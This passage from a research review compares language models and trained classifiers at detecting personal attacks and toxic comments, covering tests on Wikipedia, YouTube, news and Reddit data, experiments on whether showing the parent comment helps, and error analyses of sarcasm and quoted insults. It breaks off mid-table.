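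### Twelve language models on the Wikipedia data

In December 2025, Chen and Yu used the Wikipedia labels to compare their new classifier with twelve language models, all now superseded. Their classifier, a graph neural network, converts each comment into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and links comments whose numbers are very similar. It then combines information from each comment with information from the comments linked to it. The links reflect similar wording or subject matter rather than who replied to whom, so the results provide little evidence about whether seeing the surrounding conversation helps.

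These are the results on personal attacks for the graph model and five of the twelve language models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| Nova Premier | 0.821 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.824 | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.942 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.865 | 0.941 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
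| Nova Lite | 0.927 | 0.608 | 0.734 | 0.800 |

The graph model had the highest AUC, but four language models beat it on F1, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B. Chen and Yu's title, *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, overstates that result.

The comparison was also uneven. The graph model trained on about four-fifths of the selected comments, so it learned what this particular crowd called an attack, while the language models had only their prompts. The paper doesn't print those prompts or explain how it turned a language model's answers into the graded scores that AUC needs. The graph model's lead of 1.3 points in AUC therefore mostly shows the value of training on labels from the same crowd. A fairer test would have fine-tuned one of the language models on the same comments.

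Chen and Yu describe personal attacks as harder than their other two categories, aggression and toxicity. The twelve language models' average AUC was lowest on attacks, at 0.921, compared with 0.931 on aggression and 0.940 on toxicity. On F1, however, the models did slightly worse on aggression (0.845) than on attacks (0.859). The differences are small, and the labels may explain some of them, because annotators also agreed slightly more about toxicity than about attacks.

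The precision figures come from a selection in which nearly half the comments were attacks. Llama 4 Scout's results imply that it flagged about 10% of the harmless comments. If it did the same on a site with 1 attack in 100 comments, its precision would be about 8%, compared with 88% in the test. On Wikipedia, precision would still be far below 88%, but 8% is probably too low an estimate. Most harmless comments in the labelled data came from users around the time of a block, and these are likely to be harder to tell from attacks than ordinary talk-page comments.

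### YouTube comments

Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested three language models on 5,080 English, Arabic and Indonesian comments from four YouTube videos. Two people, one of them Muminovic, labelled every comment as harmful or not and settled their disagreements by discussion. Muminovic prompted the models to judge whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" but did not define these terms in the prompt.

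| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision if 1 comment in 100 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.808 | 0.25 |

The last column applies each model's error rates to a more typical site, where few comments are attacks. Muminovic had kept only videos on which more than a fifth of comments in a trial sample were abusive, and 26.3% of comments in the final set were harmful. Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged only 2.2% of harmless comments, but at that rate three in four of its flags on the more typical site would be wrong.

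Given the same prompt, the three models differed in how readily they flagged comments. Gemini caught 206 more harmful comments than Claude but wrongly flagged 271 more harmless ones. The prompt did not define harm, so each model applied the notion of harm it had learned in training. A site that switched from one model to the other would have unintentionally changed its standard for flagging comments.

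Muminovic also compares GPT-4.1's score of 0.863 with a published 0.674 for BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned on a hate speech dataset. Muminovic warns that the datasets differ. The measures also differ, because BERT's score is F1 averaged over all classes, while GPT-4.1's is F1 for harmful comments alone. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that language models beat fine-tuned transformers. Newer models have since superseded all three language models in the test.

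### Results from 2026

The largest recent test, by Yue and Vance, used 1.25 million comments from news sites. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met this threshold. Yue and Vance measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Sonnet's results and the ratings come from a sample of about 61,000 comments. The precision figures here follow from the published error rates.

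| Model and setting | Comments flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, direct answer | 22.3% | 22% | 65% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, direct answer | 27.1% | 21% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, highest ratings | 7.5% | 37% | 37% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest ratings | 7.5% | 38% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | 3.8% | 70% | 35% | 0.44 |
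| Detoxify, highest scores | 7.6% | 54% | 54% | 0.50 |
| One annotator against the others | 10.0% | about 40% | 60% | 0.43 |

Detoxify is a free transformer classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data. On a site with 12,000 comments a day and the same share of toxic ones, Haiku's direct answers would send moderators about 2,700 comments, about 590 of them toxic. Detoxify with a threshold of 0.6 would send about 460, about 320 of them toxic. Haiku would find many more toxic comments, but moderators would have to read nearly six times as many comments.

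Part of the gap comes from how strictly each model flags comments, which a site can adjust. When Yue and Vance took only the comments with the highest ratings or scores, so that each model flagged about as many as the crowd did, Detoxify still found 54% of the toxic comments, compared with 38% for Sonnet. Detoxify had the advantage of training on labels made under Jigsaw's definition, but that can't fully explain its lead. An offensive-language classifier from the research group CardiffNLP found 56%, and Yue and Vance do not list it among the models trained on these news comments.

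Yue and Vance traced many of the language models' false positives to the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without "you" or a form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single annotator flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". To test whether the word itself was responsible, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, and the share Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

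This is a problem for a detector of personal attacks, since both insults and ordinary replies address someone. The crowd's labels are also open to question. One comment that Haiku flagged and no annotator called toxic reads, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Many moderators would call that a personal attack. Most comments in the collection had only four annotators, and the bottom row of the table shows how often one annotator disagrees with the rest. Some of Haiku's false positives are therefore probably real attacks that the crowd did not label toxic. However, Haiku did not flag the lead-paint remark when "you" was changed to "they", even though an insult to a third party is still a personal attack.

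The bias makes toxicity seem to increase with each level of reply, whereas under the crowd's labels it falls slightly. When Yue and Vance added a sentence to the rule telling Haiku that addressing someone directly is not in itself toxic, the false increase grew from 1.24 to about 1.50 percentage points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised it to 2.07. A site can edit a written policy quickly, but it needs labelled comments to check whether the edit worked.

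Yue and Vance's most relevant test for personal attacks used 5,340 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, 10.9% of which were attacks. Haiku, given the written personal-attack rule, reached a kappa of 0.65, and Detoxify reached 0.91. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, which include Wikipedia comments, so the test comments resembled its training data. Even so, a site whose comments resemble an existing training set may do better with the small classifier.

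Language models also perform poorly at applying the rules of particular communities. Mazzoni and Failla report results for GPT-5.2 on PluRule, a benchmark that pairs a Reddit comment that broke a named rule with one from the same discussion that did not. GPT-5.2 scored 54% to 58%, while a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. Given only the comment, it picked the right rule for about 40% of the violations and cleared just under 70% of the harmless comments. This is a poor result for a model that was given the rules, although they cover much more than personal attacks and choosing the exact rule is harder than spotting an insult.

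Past decisions helped more. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that takes written instructions but returns a choice and a probability instead of free text. Adding five similar past cases to the full list of rules raised Jev's score on PluRule from 48.4% to 53.6%. In the six largest communities, which had more cases to draw on, it rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. Laya, a similar model, gained 1.4 points in the first test and lost 1.4 in the second, so a site can't assume that examples will help its model.

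Results from smaller tests vary widely. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) found that Llama and DeepSeek models caught 81% to 90% of toxic messages in two Twitch channels, but only 25% to 37% of the messages they flagged were toxic. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI, GPT-5-mini caught 98% of toxic posts, but half its flags were wrong. The later GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.72. Models from one developer can differ sharply in strictness, so a site has to check its settings again whenever it upgrades its model.

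OpenAI has since released stronger models than any of its own in these tests, and none of the tests covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Those may well do better, but that needs checking, because in Yue and Vance's tests Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, did little better than Haiku on ratings and flagged even more harmless comments when it answered directly.

### What can replace Perspective

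| | Definition | Versioning | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw's, fixed | Changed without notice | 18 |
| Detoxify | Taken over from Jigsaw's labels | Stable if the site keeps its own copy | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 fixed categories | One name for whichever version is current | Several, with poor results on Weibo and Reddit posts |
| Open-weight guard models | Written by the site, or built in | Stable if the site keeps both model and prompt | Depends on the model |

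Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective and shares its weaknesses. According to its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. A site can run Detoxify on its own computers, so nobody else can withdraw or alter it, but changing what it scores as toxic requires retraining.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that checks text against categories such as hate, harassment and self-harm. It would be the easiest replacement for Perspective to install, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, an arrangement that caused trouble with Perspective. It may also be far too lenient for comment sections. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested it on Weibo and Reddit posts about otome games, a genre of romance games. The endpoint caught 12% of toxic posts in one dataset and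 6% in the other, but its accuracy was 89% and 95% because most posts were harmless.

Guard models are language models trained to check text against a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two, which anyone may use and modify. They have no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, so a site has to write its own definition of a personal attack. The multilingual Qwen3Guard has a built-in policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares both with newer models, including Mistral's Shieldstral, which is much smaller and also reads a policy from the prompt. Many guard models were designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, which are a different kind of text from one reader's insult to another.

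Guard models need more powerful hardware than Detoxify. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a high-end data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and OpenAI does not offer either version through its online service. *CoPE* (2025) names cost and delay among the main obstacles to using general language models for moderation, and proposes a small model that applies whatever policy it is given.

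Hartmann and colleagues praise guard models for letting users supply the definition, but object that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. If a moderator adds a sentence to the policy in March, the site can't compare April's flags with February's unless it has saved both versions of the policy. This problem is much easier to fix than Perspective's unannounced updates, because the site controls the prompt and can store it with a copy of the model.

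Small sites will probably use whatever their forum software offers. Discourse staff now direct former Perspective users to the company's language-model feature. When one forum owner replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 had not been good enough for their community, staff told them to try the current version.

### From a benchmark to a working site

A site may need a very different threshold from the one used in a benchmark. In the otome study, the Perspective thresholds that gave the best F1 were 0.28 on Weibo and 0.20 on Reddit, while the Talk commenting program used 0.8 by default. The researchers chose their thresholds using the comments' labels, which a new site doesn't have. Classifiers may also do worse on comments from a different source than their training data.

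Old public datasets have a further weakness as tests of language models. The Wikipedia labels have been online since 2017, so a model's training data may include some of the comments, or even the labels. That would make its results better than they would be on new comments.

Overall agreement also doesn't show which comments a model gets wrong, and two models with the same kappa can fail on quite different ones. If one wrongly flags replies containing "you", its mistakes will be concentrated in long arguments between readers, and moderators will spend their time on the liveliest discussions whether or not anyone is being abusive.

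Moderators and commenters don't take part in a benchmark, so it can't show whether moderators would trust a score too much or whether commenters would learn to phrase their insults differently.

A site can answer some of these questions by labelling its own comments under its own rule. Labelling some comments from every range of scores, including the lowest, and weighting the results by how common each range is on the site is more efficient than labelling a random sample. If 1 comment in 100 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten attacks, too few to measure recall. The low scores matter because the model would miss any attacks among them.

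## Experiments on whether the surrounding conversation matters

Most of the classifiers and language models described so far judge each comment alone. Moderators usually see the surrounding discussion, which they want because a reply such as "Great argument!" can be praise under one comment and mockery under another. But Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, found no improvement when they also gave classifiers the parent comment. Either the parent comment matters less than moderators think, or the usual tests can't measure its effect.

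### Wikipedia comments with and without the parent

Pavlopoulos and colleagues first checked whether context changes people's judgements. Two separate groups of annotators labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, with three people per comment in each group. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion.

| | Toxic with context | Harmless with context | Total |
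|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Harmless alone | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine (3.6%) changed to toxic and four (1.6%) to harmless. One of the four read, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The parent comment had said that people might misinterpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, and the commenter was asking how.

Some of the 13 labels would probably have changed by chance. Suppose 40% of annotators would call a comment toxic, whether or not they see its parent. A majority of three will then call it toxic 35% of the time, so two groups of three will disagree about it nearly half the time. A third group, also without context, would have shown how many labels change by chance.

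To train classifiers, the researchers had annotators label 20,000 further comments, half of them with context and half without. The two halves contained different comments, so the researchers could not count how many labels changed with context, but annotators labelled 1.5% of the comments toxic with context and 0.6% without. The researchers then trained a range of classifiers, some on the comment alone and some on the comment with its parent. They tested all of them on comments that people had labelled in context, and including the parent comment did not measurably improve the results.

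The classifiers had few toxic comments to learn from. The 10,000 comments labelled in context included 151 toxic ones, compared with 59 in the other half. If the two halves were otherwise alike, only about 90 comments were toxic because of what came before them. A held-out fifth of the 10,000 would contain about 30 toxic comments of any kind, too few to reveal a modest improvement. The researchers blamed the rarity of such comments and called for larger datasets.

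### News comments and "Keep the hell out"

A larger dataset came from Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. They took 10,000 news-site comments that annotators had already labelled without the parent, and had five new people label each one with it. A comment's score here is the share of its annotators who called it toxic, and its context sensitivity is

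δ = score without the parent − score with the parent

A positive δ means that the comment looked worse when shown alone. The researchers illustrate this with the reply "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only those words will probably take them as a hostile order, but the parent comment asks, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", so the reply is the name of a film.

A classifier that receives only the reply can't make this correction, because the same four words always get the same score. Joining the parent comment to the reply provides the necessary information but may not help. A model that adds up weights for word fragments would count "hell" twice and could give a higher score. A transformer can connect the reply with "title" and "movie", but learning that such a connection should lower the score requires training examples in which the parent changed the label.

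Context can also make a comment seem more toxic. Of the people who saw "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" alone, 36.6% called it toxic. When the parent comment, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", was shown too, 80% did, so δ was −43.4 points.

When annotators saw the parent comment, the score fell for 24.3% of the 10,000 comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, 94.7% of the comments kept their label.

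The 5.3% of comments that changed label are a better guide than the figures for rising and falling scores, because a score can change simply when the number of annotators does. Xenos and colleagues say that ten people originally labelled each comment, but Yue and Vance counted exactly four for two-thirds of the comments they used from the same collection. If one person objected each time, the score would fall from 0.25 with four annotators to 0.20 with five, although opinion had hardly changed.

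### The studies disagree on direction

The 2020 study found more toxic comments, in both of its datasets, when annotators saw the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues say it found fewer, and they call their own result consistent with it.

A third dataset helps explain the difference. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) re-examined about 8,000 tweets that Menini and colleagues had collected. The same group of annotators had labelled each tweet first by itself and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets.

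| | Wikipedia | News sites | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled both ways | 250 | 10,000 | About 8,000 |
| Context shown | Parent and discussion title | Parent | One to five earlier tweets |
| Who labelled with context | A separate group | New annotators, at a later date | The same group, three months later |
| Labels changed | 5.2% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Main direction | Towards toxic | Towards harmless | Towards harmless |

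The news result has an obvious weakness. The annotators who saw the parent comment were new, and none of them labelled the comments without it, so they may simply have been more tolerant than the original annotators. Yue and Vance report that the original annotators called 7.2% of these comments toxic and the new ones 1.2%. (This net fall of six points exceeds the 5.3% of labels that Xenos and colleagues report as changed, so the two teams must have drawn the line between toxic and harmless differently.) The number of annotators per comment can't explain the drop, because Yue and Vance estimate that an unlimited number of the original annotators would still have called about 6.5% of the wider collection toxic. The drop therefore reflects some mixture of the parent comment's effect and the change of annotators.

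On Twitter, the same annotators judged the comments with and without the parent, and most changes were still towards harmless. This suggests that seeing the parent explains at least part of the fall in toxic labels on news sites. The opposite shift on Wikipedia may also be real, because it appeared again in the 20,000 extra comments. However, the design of the 250-comment experiment could have contributed to it. Annotators who saw the parent also had to say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, which may have made them look for hostility.

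The effect of context probably also depends on the site. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that tweets which became harmless in context often contained swear words used for emphasis, in conversations about food, family or hobbies. Annotators could relabel many such tweets as harmless once they saw the conversation. On Wikipedia, annotators had initially called only 11 of the 250 comments toxic, so few labels could change from toxic to harmless.

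One of the Twitter researchers also read all 1,070 changed tweets and sorted them by the reason for the change:

- In 55% of cases, the context was needed to judge the tweet.
- In 21%, the annotators had made a mistake the first time.
- In 10%, they made a mistake the second time, perhaps because the context misled them.
- In 14%, the tweet was unclear either way and the label was arbitrary.

By this count, context made a real difference to about 7% of the tweets rather than 12%. The sorting depends on one person's judgement, but it supports the suspicion that some of the Wikipedia and news labels also changed for reasons unrelated to the parent comment.

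### Why 5% of comments can be a large part of a moderator's work

Overall, the label changes in one comment out of twenty. The change is much more likely in comments that a classifier has flagged, which are most of what moderators read.

In the 250-comment experiment, 4 of the 11 comments that looked toxic alone lost the label in context, while 9 of the 239 that looked harmless gained it. On the news sites, the share of comments labelled toxic fell from 7.2% to 1.2%, so at least five in six toxic labels disappeared. On Twitter, about half as many tweets counted as toxic once annotators had seen the conversation. None of these figures measures the effect of context alone, because rare labels tend to disappear on any second reading, and the news figure also includes the effect of changing annotators. Still, they make it quite plausible that moderators often need to see the parent comment to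 judge the comments in their queue, even if most comments on the site can be judged alone.

Ignoring context can also cause attacks to be missed. Nine of the 16 Wikipedia comments that were labelled toxic in context had looked harmless alone. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels made without context would have missed all nine, and a moderator who read only flagged comments would not have seen them.

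### How a gain disappears in an average

Comments that depend on their parent comment are so rare that a classifier can get much better at judging them with little visible change in its overall accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comments depend on the parent, and that a classifier without the parent misjudges 12 of those 20 and 50 of the other 980. Its accuracy is 93.8%. If adding the parent halves the errors on the 20, accuracy rises to 94.4%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. If the extra text also causes six more errors on the other 980, the gain disappears.

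Xenos and colleagues found this pattern in Perspective API. They scored each news comment with and without its parent comment's text, and measured how far each score was from the share of annotators who called the comment toxic in context. Adding the parent did not visibly change this error over all 10,000 comments, but clearly reduced it among comments whose δ was at least 0.2 in either direction.

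That is the best evidence here that a detector can benefit from seeing the parent comment, even though the model was not trained to use one. The improvement was limited, though. With or without the parent comment, Perspective's error grew as comments became more sensitive to context, probably because the people who labeled its training data had not seen the parent comments.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues argue that joining the texts is part of the problem, because it obscures who said what and in what order. They tested neural networks that process each earlier message separately and account for the conversation's structure, and they report better results. They first removed tweets with arbitrary labels and corrected labels they considered wrong, so their test was cleaner than one on a comment section would be.

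### Predicting which comments need their parent

If only a few comments depend on the parent, a site could try to identify them and tell moderators when to read the parent. Xenos and colleagues trained four models to predict δ from the comment alone. The best, built on the early transformer BERT, was off by 9.2 points on average, compared with 11.6 points for always guessing the average δ.

The researchers also tested the models as classifiers. A comment counted as context-sensitive if its score fell by more than the combined standard errors of the two groups of annotators, a margin that roughly allowed for chance. The BERT model reached an AUC of 0.80, and its average precision across thresholds was about 0.42, compared with 0.13 for guessing.

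A model can detect from a reply alone that the parent comment matters. The researchers suggest that the reply's wording often shows this, as in "NO!!", which plainly answers something. Simply adding the parent's text did not improve the predictions.

They then used the model to pick the 250 comments most likely to be context-sensitive from about two million, and had people label them with the parent comment shown. Scores changed for more of these comments than in a random set of 250, and annotators more often said that the parent had helped them. The model can therefore find useful training examples as well as prompt a moderator to read the parent comment.

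This test of the model as a classifier covered only comments that look worse alone than in context. It did not count comments that look friendly alone but not in context, such as "Great argument!" in reply to an insult. A prompt based on this model might help moderators clear harmless comments, but there is no evidence that it would help them find hidden attacks.

### Language models shown the parent

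Language models can read the parent comment without special training, so they might do what the older classifiers could not. Yue and Vance tested this in 2026 by asking models to rate replies from news sites, first alone and then with the parent comment shown. They instructed the models to rate only the reply.

| Model | Text shown | Replies flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reply alone | 22.4% | 0.25 |
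| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reply and parent | 30.9% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Reply alone | 27.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Reply and parent | 30.0% | 0.20 |

When shown the parent comment, both models flagged more replies and agreed less with the human labels. Agreement also fell by about 0.06 for three of the open-weight models and hardly changed for the other two, although the figures for these five models without the parent also include comments that are not replies.

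Kappa alone can't show how well a model uses the parent comment, because the annotators had judged each reply without it. A model that used the parent perfectly would disagree with them whenever the parent changed the right answer. Yue and Vance therefore also compared Haiku with the annotators who had seen the parent in the 2021 experiment. Those annotators called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while Haiku flagged 30.4%, so its precision would have been only 4% even if it had caught every toxic reply.

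Those annotators may have been unusually tolerant, but the direction of the difference is still informative. People who saw the parent comment found far fewer toxic replies than those who didn't, while Haiku found more.

The parent comment also raised the share of toxic replies that Haiku flagged, mostly when the parent was civil. With the parent, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones, compared with 65% and 68% without it. The gap between the two kinds of reply was larger for the open-weight model Qwen, which flagged 27% of toxic replies to civil comments and 17% of those to toxic ones. A moderator who relied on either model would be more likely to miss the second attack in an exchange than the first.

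Including the parent comment also did not stop the models from mistaking "you" for a sign of hostility. When both the reply and its parent addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless direct replies to an opening comment and 50% of harmless replies five or more levels down. Replacing "you" with "they" in both comments lowered these rates only to 30% and 41%, so something else about long exchanges between two people also led the model to flag harmless replies.

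The basic 2020 finding therefore still holds for news comments, since adding the parent comment did not improve overall agreement with people. The newer result is worse, because the older classifiers showed no consistent harm from the added context. The finding is less certain for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Yue and Vance ran models on talk-page comments with and without the parent, but they don't report how including it changed the answers.

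### Longer histories in private messages

Private conversations offer much more context than a single parent comment. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. Annotators saw the ten messages before each one they judged. The researchers then gave the language model Llama 4 Scout the 50 preceding messages and had it recheck every message it flagged.

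Only 40 of the 7,525 test messages were harassment. The system found 24 of them, a recall of 60%. Its first stage alone raised 156 false alarms, and the second check reduced these to 109, for a precision of 18%. An older toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, found 13 of the 40 and raised 135 false alarms.

The comparison can't show whether the extra context caused this improvement, because the two systems also differed in size, training and instructions, and the researchers did not report testing the language model without the earlier messages. They had also refined its prompts dozens of times based on its results on the labelled messages, which probably inflated its measured performance. The labels were unreliable too. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.11.

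In the one direct comparison, by contrast, toxic-bert did substantially worse when Lu and colleagues gave it whole conversations instead of single messages. They think this is because it was trained mainly on short texts. The finding fits the 2020 result and gives a site good reason to test an older classifier before using it on whole threads.

### Context that the parent comment doesn't contain

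Moderators who say they need context often mean more than the previous comment. For example, a moderator can recognise "Still here, Martin?" as harassment only by reading the writer's earlier comments.

The relationship between two people can matter just as much. "You absolute idiot" may be affectionate between friends and hostile between strangers. Fifty earlier messages would give some idea of the relationship, but a single parent comment might not. In the Twitter data, tweets were more likely to be labeled harmless when annotators saw more of the conversation, as one would expect if many of the original toxic labels came from swearing between friends.

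Community rules are another kind of context, and they determine what is allowed as well as what a comment means. Xenos and colleagues note that a comedian may provoke an audience, but bouncers may throw out a heckler. Their experiment tested only the parent comment, not such differences. Language models can sometimes use this kind of context, as one did when Mazzoni and Failla gave it similar past decisions by moderators.

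The experiments on parent comments therefore can't refute the moderators' broader claim. Showing annotators more of the conversation isn't enough to test it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing all the earlier comments in a discussion, many annotators stopped paying attention to the context. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and asked the extra question about the parent to make sure that annotators had read it.

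## Error analyses: sarcasm, quotation and insults without rude words

On a Wikipedia talk page, someone called another editor "inherently stupid" and announced that the article's introduction would be changed. The reply was "Great argument!" Pavlopoulos and colleagues list this reply among comments that are hard to label without the parent comment, but the parent comment only partly settles how to label it.

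A classifier that receives only the reply gives it a low score because of its two friendly words. A reader who sees the parent comment can tell that the praise is sarcastic, but the reply still isn't a personal attack. It mocks an argument that was itself an insult, so a moderator might well delete the parent and leave the reply. To judge the reply correctly, software has to detect that the writer means the opposite of the literal words, and then determine whether the intended meaning belittles a person.

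Mock insults cause the opposite error. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on dialogue from television comedies. When one friend teased another with "you big liar!", every model classed the line as obnoxious sarcasm, although the annotators had marked it as not sarcastic. A site can't correct both errors by moving the threshold for flagging comments, because lowering it to catch a sarcastic "Great argument!" would also flag a lot of sincere praise, and raising it to allow friendly teasing would let real insults through.

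### Disputes about the definition

Whether some of these count as mistakes depends on how a personal attack is defined. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, labelled Reddit comments using criteria that Habernal and colleagues drew up in 2018. Under these criteria, personal attacks include ridicule, sarcasm, condescension, and accusations of ignorance or faulty reasoning. A sarcastic "Great argument!" would therefore be an attack, but it could easily pass under the rule that Yue and Vance gave Claude, which exempts disagreement.

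The choice of definition also affects how well moderators appear to do. By the broad definition, 7% of the visible comments on r/politics, a Reddit forum, were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most 10% of all attacks there. Wei and colleagues suspect that the moderators hold back to look politically neutral. But the moderators may not regard sarcasm as an attack, and under a narrower definition fewer of the comments they left up would be attacks.

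Quoted abuse raises a similar problem. Wulczyn and colleagues let annotators mark quoted insults separately but still counted them as attacks, so a complaint such as "Dana called me an idiot. Can an administrator help?" can enter the training data as an attack. A classifier that flags similar complaints is reproducing its labels correctly, but in a review queue the flag is still a false positive because the person flagged is the victim. A better model won't help, but a site that trains its own could presumably correct the labels by no longer counting quoted insults as attacks.

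Other mistakes about reported abuse come from the model. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a post warning that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right online movement, ruins people's lives. The classifier classified the post as hateful after the researchers added a long background text about groypers, apparently because it associated the writer with the group's ideology.

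The added background also turned 158 correct detections of hate, 3.6% of the test posts, into misses. Many of these were short, openly hateful posts paired with a much longer description. The count leaves out any errors that the background corrected, so it doesn't show whether the background made detection better or worse overall.

### What researchers found when they read the mistakes

In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues combined a range of classifiers and applied them to 223,549 Wikipedia comments. They did this so that the remaining mistakes would be ones that all the approaches of the time shared. The combination did little better than the individual classifiers, with an F1 of 0.79 compared with 0.78 for logistic regression on character fragments. They identified inconsistent labelling as one of the open problems.

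An early ChatGPT model had the same problem. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) sorted the model's errors on comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The categories include sarcasm, missing context, and subtle toxicity such as arrogance and passive aggression. But in 46 cases the researchers decided the human label was wrong.

For the 2025 YouTube study, Muminovic and a second annotator read 200 comments: 50 false positives, 50 false negatives and 100 borderline cases. They grouped the comments by theme but did not count the number in each group. All three models missed sarcasm, mock praise and coded ridicule. Some of the missed comments contained no rude words. GPT-4.1 let through "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude 3 Opus let through "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman comics.

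The false positives varied more from model to model. Gemini often flagged expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself", while Claude tended to flag jokes and exaggeration. All three models wrongly flagged the same comment only 12 times in the collection, while Claude, which had the fewest false positives, had 83. A site that acted only when all three agreed would avoid most false positives but miss every attack that any one of them missed, so even more sarcastic insults would get through.

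Some of the false positives are debatable. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the annotators accepted as exaggerated criticism of a performance, although the comment also belittles a particular person.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, GPT-5.4-mini judged 766 Reddit posts that three researchers had labelled. It missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 harmless ones.

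| Error | Kind of post | Posts | Share of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Sarcasm or mild derision towards people | 10 | 42% |
| Missed | Contempt for AI-generated content, often as "slop" | 9 | 38% |
| Missed | Quoted AI text, or venting with no clear target | 3 | 13% |
| Missed | A label such as "AI bro" in otherwise neutral text | 2 | 8% |
| Wrongly flagged | Criticism of AI products or companies in strong words | 13 | 41% |
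| Wrongly flagged | Disagreement without insults | 9 | 28% |
| Wrongly flagged | Jokes, satire, quotes and remarks about oneself | 7 | 22% |
| Wrongly flagged | Reports of harassment by the other side | 3 | 9% |

More than two-thirds of the false positives were harsh criticism or plain disagreement, despite an instruction in the prompt to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default. Nine of the missed posts expressed contempt for AI-generated content. Such contempt counts as toxic in this study but is not a personal attack. Of the other 15 misses, 10 were sarcasm or mild derision.

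About half the posts came from communities devoted to arguing about AI. In that sample of 382, the model missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 harmless ones, or 9% of the harmless posts. In general AI communities, it wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless posts. A site that tests a model on its calmer discussions will therefore underestimate the rate of false positives in its angriest ones.

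Whether a comment is criticism or an attack can depend on one word. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* treats "The developers are greedy" as toxic because it demeans the developers, but a moderator on a game review site could reasonably call it fair comment.

### Sarcasm affects classifiers and language models differently

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, tried to isolate the effect of sarcasm. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, and three annotators labelled each one for hate speech and sarcasm. Under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", the writer of one harmless sarcastic entry answers that minibus and taxi drivers do.

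The researchers tested four transformer classifiers, fine-tuned on older Turkish datasets, and two language models that were given only a written definition of hate speech. The table shows results for both language models and one of the classifiers, which is based on a Turkish version of BERT. The shares of harmless entries that were flagged are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Hateful entries caught: not sarcastic | Hateful entries caught: sarcastic | Harmless entries flagged: not sarcastic | Harmless entries flagged: sarcastic |
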